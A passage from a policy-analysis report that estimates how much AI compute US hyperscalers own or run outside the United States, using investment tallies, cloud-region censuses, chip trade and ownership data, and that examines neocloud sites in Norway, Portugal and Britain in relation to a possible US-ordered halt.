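Some of those plans will fail or shrink. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, for 12 percent of projects. The rate was 36 percent in Russia and 30 percent in both Malaysia and Pakistan. Announced sums can also cover several years of building. US companies' share of working capacity is lower than 48 percent if they announce large investments earlier than their competitors do, and higher if most of the unassigned projects never go ahead.

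#### Landlords and suppliers on the operator list

Equinix, a US company, rents out data center space to other companies. Sometimes counting an Equinix building as American doesn't change the total. For example, Oracle's cloud for European customers in Frankfurt uses Equinix as a partner, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026), and would count as American anyway because Oracle runs it. But if a German bank ran its own servers in an Equinix building, Equinix would be only the landlord, and the capacity should not count as American.

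Dell mainly sells hardware, and VMware sells software that customers can run on their own machines. Checking each case should have removed most projects where Dell was only a supplier. It would not necessarily have removed Equinix, because a landlord can reasonably be said to operate a data center. The effect on the total is probably small, since Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are the US companies that appear most often in the dataset.

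The default list also omits Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. The researchers could still have identified these companies project by project, but they were more likely to recognize an operator that was on the list.

#### The age of the data

Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and spending has grown substantially since then. The large cloud and internet companies invested $142 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. At that rate, the $360 billion in the dataset equals about two and a half quarters of their spending.

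The 2026 conference version of *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* uses the same 775 projects and reports the same percentages, so the 48 percent figure still describes the market in 2024.

### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, avoided the problem of unknown operators by choosing nine cloud providers, which together have about 70 percent of the global market, and looking up where each one offers AI chips. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

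The researchers counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centers in one area. Customers choose a region when they rent computing capacity. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. In 24 of those countries, at least some of the chips were suitable for training AI models. The other nine countries had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any regions offering AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

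Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty", or national control over AI computing. The first is how much AI compute is on a country's territory. The second is the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the third is the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. An Amazon data center in Germany with Nvidia chips would be German at the first level and American at the other two.

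The second level is the most relevant to a halt, although it does not separate owners from operators as carefully as a halt would require. The census identifies the company that offers the cloud service, which may rent the building or even the chips. US companies run 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. American and Chinese companies together run 95 percent. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions run by their own companies. Other countries depend on foreign providers, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

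Dependence on the United States is even greater at the third level. Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic that draws on the Oxford research.

#### The American share of regions abroad

The reported totals can also be used to roughly estimate the American share abroad. Of the 132 AI regions, 26 are in the United States and 106 are abroad. Even if US companies run all 26 domestic regions, they must run at least 61 of the 106 abroad, or 58 percent. Of the regions abroad, 22 are in China. If US companies run none of those, they run at least 61 of the 84 regions outside both countries, or 73 percent.

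The 73 percent is close to the 75 percent that Richardson and colleagues found among projects with a known operator. The similarity is limited support for either figure, because both methods favor large, well-known companies. The census includes no Korean, Indian or Emirati providers, so it misses any regions they run. ITPro quotes the researchers' warning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

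The census also leaves out Oracle, Meta's private data centers, government supercomputers and the neoclouds. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* lists 18 major neoclouds and describes the list as incomplete. Adding Oracle would raise the American count, while adding Nebius and Nscale would lower the American share. The 58 percent figure is therefore a minimum only for the nine providers in the census.

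#### Why region counts say little about size

A region counts once whether it offers a few dozen AI chips or 100,000. The European Union has 27 regions and the United States has 26, so by this count the European Union has more AI compute. If every region had the same capacity, the United States would have only 20 percent of the total. Synergy's figure of 54 percent for the large companies' data centers measures something different, but it suggests that American regions are much larger than average.

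An earlier census by the same team provides more direct evidence. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found 187 cloud regions run by six American and Chinese providers. Of these, 101 offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The United States was ahead of China in more advanced chips, with 18 of the 48 regions that offered Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and eight of the nine that offered the newer H100. The ninth was in the Netherlands. The share of regions located in the United States was 22 percent for any of the GPUs studied, 38 percent for the A100 and 89 percent for the H100.

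Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the kind of chip they had. The United States, China and 15 other countries made up the "Compute North", which had A100s or H100s, chips suitable for developing AI models. Thirteen "Compute South" countries had only older chips better suited to running models. The rest of the world had no AI regions from the six providers and was called the "Compute Desert".

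This first census covered only Nvidia chips, so it missed Google's TPUs. The researchers also knew that it did not measure how many chips each region had. They interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would or could say how many GPUs a region had, a number the companies treat as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than foreign regions did. Some regions had so few that only a limited number of customers could use them.

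The interviews also suggest why a provider may have many regions abroad but little training capacity there. Developers could usually send a training run to the United States without much loss of performance, so providers had little reason to build large clusters everywhere. Trained models that answer users in real time work better when they are near those users, and older chips are often good enough to run them. In 2023, many foreign regions were therefore probably more useful for running models than for training them, and closing many of them might do relatively little to stop the development of new models.

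Large training sites have since opened abroad, but the number of cloud regions has grown more slowly than capacity. Six major providers had 238 cloud regions at the start of 2026, 7 percent more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. In the year to August 2026, the capacity of large cloud and internet companies grew by 36 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). The two figures cover different companies and slightly different periods, but the gap suggests that most of the growth came from larger data centers and expansion within existing regions, and a census of regions would miss most of that growth.

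The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which worked with the Oxford team, now has an automated successor to the census. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the original method as reliable and cheap, but says its main limitation is that it can't show how many chips there are. The automated version collects data directly from the providers' software interfaces and counts availability zones, which are subdivisions of cloud regions. It covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave are due to follow.

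Counting zones still doesn't measure how much computing capacity each one has. The OECD classifies each zone by the most capable chip it offers, so a zone with any A100s is in the same top category as one with thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Its main indicators also group zones by country, without separating American providers from others. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data center capacity. Combined with the provider's nationality, those estimates would let researchers weight each location by size, which they can't do reliably with the region counts or investment figures.

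## Inferring the American share from chip ownership and chip location

Counts of data centers and cloud regions miss any that researchers fail to find. Another approach starts from the world's total stock of AI chips and breaks it down by the country where the chips end up and by the company that owns them. Epoch AI has published estimates of both. Neither breakdown shows who owns the chips outside the United States, but together they suggest that hyperscalers own roughly half of the AI compute outside the United States and China, though a share as low as a third or as high as 70 percent is also plausible.

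### Where the chips end up

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records can show where they go next. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a finished part. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database, last updated on November 12, 2026, that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, since chips that China makes for itself may never cross a border. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

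The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the US share of new AI compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. The report is secondhand and wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its figure is less certain than the 72 percent. It also puts China's share at 18 percent by number of chips, compared with 10 percent by computing speed. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average elsewhere, which 何 attributes to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

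Customs records track shipments, and a chip may be shipped several times before it is used. Nvidia's direct customers are often companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI notes that around 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data center sales to those customers were for end users based in the United States and Europe. If trade records include a server's first shipment but not its last, they assign its chips to the wrong country.

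Two countries can also report the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 80,000 to 107,000 chips. If all were H100s, they would be about half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025. An error of that size hardly affects the US share, but several like it would noticeably change the 18 percent left for other countries.

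*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older estimate, reached a similar US share by a very different method. It covered about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Each system, when it began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States had about 75 percent of the total performance, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent.

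The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, although its compilers thought its distribution was broadly representative. It included few of Google's TPUs, because Google publishes little about where it installs them. It also left out clusters below the 1 percent threshold, which customs records do capture. If countries other than the United States and China have a disproportionate number of small clusters, that could explain their 18 percent share in the newer data. The newer figure is better to use because it doesn't depend on finding each site.

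### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership estimates are based on its estimates of how many chips each designer has sold. Its *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most estimates for individual chips have a 90 percent range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium chips the least.

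The next step is to assign the chips to owners. This is simple for chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to China, since it has found no evidence of large sales elsewhere.

Nvidia's chips, which make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, are harder to assign to owners. Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers, but it regularly reports the share of its data center revenue that comes from large cloud companies as a group, which was about half for most of 2025. Epoch AI assumes this group is Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the share to around 60 percent. Epoch AI divides this among the five companies using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia,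 which it checks against each company's capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent.

Hyperscalers also pay less per chip, and Epoch AI adjusts for this. If their discount is 5 to 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than they would at the average price.

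Epoch AI reports that, by this method, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If Nvidia chips provide 62 percent of the world's AI compute and hyperscalers own 60 percent of those chips, Nvidia chips account for about 37 of the 71 percentage points. Google's and Amazon's own chips account for most of the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The table uses that total to convert Epoch AI's other estimates into shares. The Tesla figure is from September 2025, and the others are from the end of that year.

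| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 550,000 | 2.8% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| All others | about 3.2 million | about 16% |

#### What ownership means in these data

According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria because it aims to show which companies control AI compute. If a technology company and outside investors own a data center together, Epoch AI generally assigns all of it to the technology company, as it does for Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns jointly with investors.

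Because rented capacity counts for the company that rents it out, the 71 percent leaves out whatever hyperscalers rent from neoclouds.

#### What falls under "Other"

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining owners. Neoclouds are probably the largest group. The others include state-sponsored projects, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI's charts also put Tesla under "Other", even though its capacity is known. Some of the chips in this category are probably in China, because the estimate of Chinese ownership excludes smuggled chips. This exclusion is one reason the estimate is lower than China's share by location.

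### Combining the two totals

Because the ownership data don't record location, one quantity is missing: the amount of AI compute in the United States that belongs to anyone other than the five hyperscalers. Call this n, measured as a percentage of the world total. The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so hyperscalers own 72 − n there. They own 71 percent worldwide, and whatever they don't have in the United States must be abroad:

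71 − (72 − n) = n − 1

The estimate of hyperscalers' foreign holdings depends on how much other companies own in the United States, because the hyperscalers' worldwide capacity is almost equal to the total capacity located in the country. If hyperscalers owned nearly all the capacity in the United States, they would have almost nothing left to put abroad. Each additional percentage point that SpaceXAI or CoreWeave owns in the United States means the hyperscalers must have one more point abroad.

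If the hyperscalers have no chips in China, which seems close to the truth, all their chips abroad are in the 18 percent located outside the United States and China. The table gives the result for three values of n.

| n | Hyperscalers' holdings abroad, in points | Share of capacity outside the US and China | Share of all foreign capacity | Share of hyperscalers' own chips that are abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
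| 5 | 4 | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| 10 | 9 | 50% | 32% | 13% |
| 15 | 14 | 78% | 50% | 20% |

Without an estimate of n, the two totals are consistent with the hyperscalers owning anywhere from zero to 100 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China. n is at least 1, because hyperscalers can't own a negative amount of compute abroad. It is at most 19, because companies other than the hyperscalers own 29 percent of the world's AI compute, and 10 points of that are in China. Each additional point of n raises the hyperscalers' share by between five and six percentage points.

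### How much other companies own in the United States

The holdings of a few large owners set a minimum for n. SpaceXAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents in Tennessee add 2.8 points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI used 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Use can include rented capacity, so the ownership figure is the right one here, but using the other estimate would change n by only 0.3 points.

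CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a figure Epoch AI worked out mainly from the electrical capacity that CoreWeave reports each quarter. It includes about 70,000 that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. Some of CoreWeave's chips are abroad, including those at its site in Norway. If 90 percent are in the United States, CoreWeave adds 3.8 points. Tesla adds another 0.6 if all its training capacity is there too. These three companies bring n to about 7.

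Other American owners must raise the share further. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. By that estimate, those 15 companies together have less than 4.3 points, some of it in Europe. National laboratories and companies with their own clusters add an unknown amount.

Nvidia's sales to state-sponsored projects, about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025, help to set the upper limit on n. Nvidia sold almost three times as much computing capacity that year as in 2024, so 2025 probably accounts for about two thirds of the capacity it has sold since 2022. Since Nvidia's chips are a little over 60 percent of the world total, the projects' 2025 purchases come to about 6 percent of the world's AI compute (0.15 × 0.67 × 0.62). Nvidia has said that these customers are mainly based in Canada, France, the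 Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. If they keep the chips outside the United States, the upper limit on n falls from 19 to about 13.

This limit is approximate, because customers may have their chips in a different country from their headquarters, as with Core42 in New York State. If a third of the chips sold to state-sponsored projects were in the United States, n could be as high as 15. Chips held by foreign owners outside China with no state sponsor would lower the limit.

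A range of 7 to 13 seems reasonable for n, and 10 is a fair central guess. Hyperscalers would then own 33 to 67 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China, or 50 percent if n is 10. CoreWeave's foreign chips would add about two percentage points to the American total.

### Errors of a few points

The calculation takes a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either one change the result a lot. The next table shows the hyperscalers' share of capacity outside the United States and China when each total changes by three points and China's share stays at 10 percent.

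| Hyperscalers' share of world total | US share of world total | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 72% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 74% | 72% | 39% | 67% | 94% |
| 68% | 72% | 6% | 33% | 61% |
| 71% | 69% | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| 71% | 75% | 7% | 40% | 73% |
| 74% | 69% | 48% | 71% | 95% |
| 68% | 75% | Impossible | 20% | 53% |

With n at 10, the answer could be between 20 and 71 percent. One entry is impossible because, if hyperscalers owned only 68 percent of the world's AI compute and 75 percent of it were in the United States, other companies' US holdings would have to be at least 7 percent of the world total.

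The ownership total could realistically be off by three percentage points. If hyperscalers own 55 percent of Nvidia's chips instead of 60 percent, their share of the world total would be about three points lower. The lower figure is plausible because, for the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed only slightly over 50 percent of its data center revenue to its five largest cloud customers.

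A mistake about how many chips exist usually affects the estimated share less than a mistake about who bought them. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 1.35 million H100s. If the true number were 1.5 times as high, the hyperscalers' share would rise by only about one percentage point, because the extra chips would also increase the world total. Epoch AI leaves out the hundreds of thousands of in-house chips that Meta has installed. Including them would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly.

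Errors in China's share of the world's AI compute would also change the central estimate. If China had 13 percent, only 15 percent would be left for other countries, and the estimate would rise from 50 to 60 percent. If China had 7 percent, the estimate would fall to 43 percent.

### Different dates

The two totals also have different end dates. The ownership figure is for the end of 2025, while the location figure appears to include chips shipped in the first half of 2026. Those six months matter because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, chips sold in the first half of 2026 would account for about 37 percent of all the computing power sold up to the middle of that year.

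One way to match the dates is to work out the US share at the end of 2025. If 78 percent of the newest chips went to the United States and the overall share is 72 percent, the share of the older chips must have been lower:

(72 − 0.37 × 78) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 68.5

If the United States hosts 68.5 percent of world capacity instead of 72 percent, hyperscalers own n + 2.5 percentage points abroad, out of about 21.5 points outside the United States and China. The central estimate of their share outside the two countries rises to 58 percent, with a range of 44 to 72 percent for values of n from 7 to 13. Their share of all foreign capacity, including China's, is 30 to 49 percent. Richardson and colleagues found 48 percent by investment value, which is near the top of that range.

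The other correction is to project the ownership figure forward. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight points in the seven quarters to the end of 2025. If it kept rising at that pace, it was about 73 percent by the middle of 2026. With 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and n at 10, hyperscalers would own 11 of the 18 points elsewhere, or 61 percent. The two corrections give fairly similar results, and under both, the uncorrected 50 percent appears somewhat low.

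Both corrections are uncertain. According to an earlier Epoch AI estimate, the United States had about 75 percent of frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. If that were the right figure for all AI compute, the central estimate would fall to 40 percent. The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising, since Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

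The ownership figures are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's newest TPUs to own directly, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. If those chips go into American data centers, the hyperscalers' share of the world total will be lower than if Google had kept them, but n will be higher by the same amount. The estimate of what hyperscalers own abroad won't change as long as both numbers are up to date.

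The delay between a chip's sale and its use adds a smaller error. Vendors usually record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can then take weeks or months to come into use. At the current growth rate, one quarter's sales are about a fifth of all the AI compute sold to date. If foreign data centers take longer to install chips than American ones do, customs records overstate the share of working capacity that is abroad.

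### Company accounts as a rough check

US companies' annual reports usually list the value of property in the United States separately from property in other countries, which provides a check that doesn't depend on customs records or on n. If n is between 5 and 15, 6 to 20 percent of the hyperscalers' AI chips are abroad. A much higher or lower share of property abroad might seem to count against that range.

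The comparison is only rough, because property includes land, buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Suppose a company reports $100 billion of property in the United States and $30 billion abroad, so that 23 percent is abroad. If AI equipment is the same fraction of its property everywhere, 23 percent of its AI equipment is abroad too. If all five hyperscalers had a similar share abroad, n would be about 17. But if AI equipment makes up 60 percent of the company's American property and only 30 percent of its foreign property, it has $60 billion of AI equipment in the United States and $9 billion abroad. Only 13 percent is then abroad, which matches an n of 10, even though the company's reported property is the same in both cases.

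The second case is probably closer to reality. Even if hyperscalers owned every AI chip outside the United States and China, only 25 percent of their chips would be abroad (18 of 71 points). By comparison, about 35 percent of large cloud and internet companies' data center capacity, excluding China, is outside the United States, according to Synergy Research Group's figures. Most of this capacity belongs to American companies, and much of it must hold ordinary servers. The share of data center capacity abroad therefore likely overstates the share of AI chips abroad.

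Depreciation also distorts book value as a measure of computing capacity. Companies write off servers over a few years and buildings over decades, so an old building can keep much of its book value after its servers have lost theirs. The mix of property also differs between companies. A large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail facilities, while Oracle leases its data centers and spends mostly on the equipment inside. For the same book value, Oracle's property abroad would therefore be much better evidence of computing capacity than Amazon's.

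## Sites that US companies own abroad, and sites they rent from neoclouds

Researchers can name only a few of the places where US companies keep AI chips abroad. The central estimate, based on chip sales and trade records, is that hyperscalers owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents outside the United States at the end of 2025. The two foreign hyperscaler sites in the earlier tally, at Waltham Cross in England and Batam in Indonesia, then had about 164,000, or 9 percent of that total. The rest is probably in older or smaller data centers and at sites with undisclosed owners, though the estimate may be too high.

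US companies also use AI compute abroad that they don't own. Microsoft in particular rents from neoclouds, and two of the sites it is due to rent will be larger than Waltham Cross. An order to Microsoft could stop its work at these sites, but the chips would still belong to a foreign company.

### Sites that hyperscalers own

Google cleared the land at Waltham Cross in January 2024 and opened the data center in September 2025, according to Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's site list. The single building has an estimated 88 megawatts of IT power and 133,000 of Google's own TPU v6e chips. A satellite image from April 2026 showed no expansion. Google owns and runs the chips, so it could stop work there without anyone else's cooperation. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses the site, but marks this as speculative.

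Oracle's site at Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, began with two buildings and 33 megawatts in May 2025, when Oracle opened a cloud region there. A third building brought it to 72 megawatts and 84,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Oracle probably doesn't own the buildings. A video from DayOne, the developer whose name is also on the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, shows fans turning on all three buildings, which is part of the evidence that they are running.

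Microsoft owns large AI sites in the United States, including a 202-megawatt site in Goodyear, Arizona, but it appears only as a tenant at the foreign sites on the September list with planned sizes of up to about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon doesn't appear at any of those foreign sites, perhaps partly because its standard buildings are hard to recognize from above.

None of these foreign sites is in India or Japan, partly because Epoch AI leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024, such as Google's data center at Inzai, near Tokyo, which opened in 2023. Most of the large figures for the two countries are for announced investments. In January 2024, Amazon announced that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen, then about $15 billion, in Japanese cloud infrastructure by 2027. In October 2025, Google announced an AI campus at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, that would cost about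 $15 billion over five years. Two months later, Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India by the end of 2029.

These sums can't be added to operating capacity. If the company spent all $15 billion on AI data centers, it would pay for about 400 megawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is more than four times the IT power at Waltham Cross. But the announced totals may also cover ordinary servers, networks and other costs.

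### How a neocloud works

A neocloud typically puts its chips in rented data center space. Many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners, whose buildings already had plenty of power and cooling, according to *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on European AI infrastructure (Sieker, 2025). Unlike hyperscalers, which sell many services to many customers, neoclouds concentrate on a few AI developers that need a lot of capacity quickly. They often build faster and charge less than hyperscalers.

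A neocloud usually signs a contract with a customer before it acquires the chips. CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus describes typical contracts of two to five years, under which customers pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. With such a contract, a neocloud can borrow most of the money for the chips and repay the lenders from the customer's payments. The neocloud, or a subsidiary it sets up for the purpose, normally holds title to the chips. Epoch AI notes that a cluster can serve as collateral for debt. Lenders may therefore end up with the chips if the neocloud defaults.

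For its first contract at Narvik, in northern Norway, Microsoft signed a binding five-year agreement with the British neocloud Nscale worth about $6.2 billion, Modern Power Systems reports. Intelligent Data Centres, a trade magazine, puts the order at about 52,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the contract covers all of them for five years, Microsoft pays about $2.70 per chip per hour.

Microsoft's payments are enough to pay for the site. The 52,000 chips need about 116 megawatts, based on the power per chip that Epoch AI uses for the same chips in Melbourne. An AI data center of that size costs about $4.4 billion. Microsoft's payments would come to 1.4 times that amount, although Nscale would also have to cover interest, electricity and staff. By the end of the contract, Nscale could own the chips free of debt, but they would be five years old.

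Who runs a rented cluster depends on the contract. In a bare-metal rental, the neocloud installs and repairs the machines, while the tenant puts its own software on them and decides which jobs run. In a managed service, the neocloud runs that software too. Public descriptions of Microsoft's contracts with Nscale don't make clear which kind they are. If Microsoft runs the clusters itself, the sites count as American even though Nscale owns the chips.

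### Nscale's sites in Norway, Portugal and Britain

Nscale is Microsoft's main neocloud partner at the foreign sites whose details are public. Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers* describes a contract for about 192,000 chips at four locations. Of these, 104,000 are for Texas, 12,600 are for Sines in Portugal, and 75,000 are for Narvik in Norway and Loughton, northeast of London, together. Microsoft has since ordered more chips for Narvik and Sines.

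#### Narvik

Narvik was originally meant for another US company, OpenAI, which announced the site in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, with a planned 230 megawatts and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial company Aker were each to own half, and OpenAI was to be one of the first customers. RCR Wireless News' *Microsoft inks $6.2 billion AI compute deal in Norway* reported that the site could later grow to 520 megawatts.

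OpenAI had wanted about half of the capacity, according to Quartz (2026), but it could not agree on final terms with Nscale and never signed. In April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) describes these as an addition to the $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI now plans to get the capacity through Microsoft, under its existing $250 billion cloud contract. If it does, an order to Microsoft could also cut off OpenAI's work at Narvik.

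The Narvik site was not yet running in July 2026, the date of the latest satellite image on the September list. Epoch AI's estimate of 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year covers two of the site's three buildings and 92 megawatts. It assumes 30,000 Rubin chips, which Nscale has promised only for 2027, and leaves out the 52,000 GB300 chips in the first contract. If Nscale installs both batches, Narvik will have about 397,000 H100-equivalents and need about 208 megawatts, which roughly fits a 230-megawatt campus. But Nscale may have replaced part of the first order with newer chips.

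Microsoft could stop all the work it runs at Narvik, including OpenAI's, but European companies would keep the chips and buildings. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* names Nscale as the owner of the data center, and Epoch AI lists Aker as an investor.

#### Sines

At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Start Campus provides the building, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) puts the site's operating capacity at 33 megawatts and 32,000 H100-equivalents, all from the first 12,600 GB300 chips.

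Epoch AI counts these chips as running from April 3, 2026, based on a company announcement that the installation was complete. But on May 5, Laxmidas (2026) wrote in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* that Nscale was still installing them. The difference hardly matters now, but it shows that even a well-documented opening date can be a month or more too early.

In the next, much larger phase, Nscale plans to install more than 66,000 Rubin chips for Microsoft from late 2027 (Nscale 2026). Epoch AI projected in July 2026 that the campus would reach 472,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, and the September list raised this to 541,000. Both figures are based on 233 megawatts. With the full 66,000 Rubin chips, the total would be about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Start Campus hopes to have six buildings and 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, but most of that capacity has no named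 chip owner or tenant.

An order to Microsoft could stop all 32,000 H100-equivalents now running, since Microsoft appears to be their only user. Nscale is investing €465 million in the expansion's second building and €230 million in infrastructure that the buildings share. If Microsoft left, Nscale would still have its chips and a financial interest in the building, and it would have good reason to look for another customer.

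#### Loughton

Loughton is the smallest of the three planned sites. Intelligent Data Centres describes a 50-megawatt facility, expandable to 90, with about 23,000 GB300 chips for Microsoft's Azure cloud from early 2027. That is about 58,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as much as Google has at Waltham Cross, about 10 kilometers away. If the US government ordered only the hyperscalers to shut down their chips, Nscale could restart those at Loughton without violating the order, but Google would have to violate it to restart those at Waltham Cross.

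### What happens after the tenant stops

Microsoft could stop work at a site it rents from Nscale within hours by closing its customers' accounts and shutting down its own jobs. To use the chips again, Nscale would have to take back the machines, erase them, replace any software Microsoft had supplied, and find new customers. That might take days or weeks if it rented to a few large customers, and longer if it rented to many small ones.

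If Microsoft keeps paying, Nscale may have no right to rent the same chips to anyone else until the contract ends. The US government could therefore order Microsoft to stop work but keep its leases. At Narvik, keeping 52,000 chips idle would cost about $1.2 billion a year under the original contract. Nscale might still find a way out of the contract, or the Norwegian government might intervene, but the order would give the US government some control over chips that no American company owns.

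If Microsoft stopped paying, perhaps arguing that the order prevents it from using the capacity, Nscale would lose the income it needs to repay its lenders and would want to restart the chips quickly. A neocloud's dependence on an American tenant is therefore useful to Washington only while the tenant keeps paying.

Replacing the customer at a site the size of Narvik would not be easy. When OpenAI dropped out, another American company took its place, but a halt would also rule out other American hyperscalers. Sieker counted 36 AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of October 2025. American developers had trained 28 of them, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, had trained two. Sieker concludes that Europe has too few leading developers to fill very large clusters, and that its other customers mostly have small or moderate needs.

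After a halt, a European neocloud would probably find it easier to divide a site among many businesses running existing models than to rent it all to one developer for training. Renting out the site again would matter more if the order covered all AI work than if it aimed only to stop the training of new leading models. It would also matter more if a Chinese developer could rent the site.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

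CoreWeave's site at Øvrebø in southern Norway has been running since July 2025. It has 42 megawatts of capacity and about 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 51,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 9 percent of the combined total for Øvrebø and the five operating American sites on the September list (Dalton, Marble, Chester, Denton and Ellendale). This supports the earlier assumption that about 90 percent of CoreWeave's chips are in the United States, though the sample leaves out CoreWeave's other sites.

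CoreWeave's Norwegian site counts as American, but an order to the five hyperscalers would not bind CoreWeave. Washington could send CoreWeave a separate order. Without one, the site would keep running unless its tenant were a hyperscaler. Epoch AI guesses that the tenant is OpenAI, which is not a hyperscaler either. Microsoft, which is a hyperscaler, has been CoreWeave's largest customer and provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus.

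Nebius is harder to classify because it is a Dutch company whose shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. It also has Microsoft as a major customer, and in September 2025 it announced a contract to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of capacity through 2031 from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The September list puts the operating part of that site at 50 megawatts and 57,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than CoreWeave has in Norway, but none of this capacity is outside the United States.

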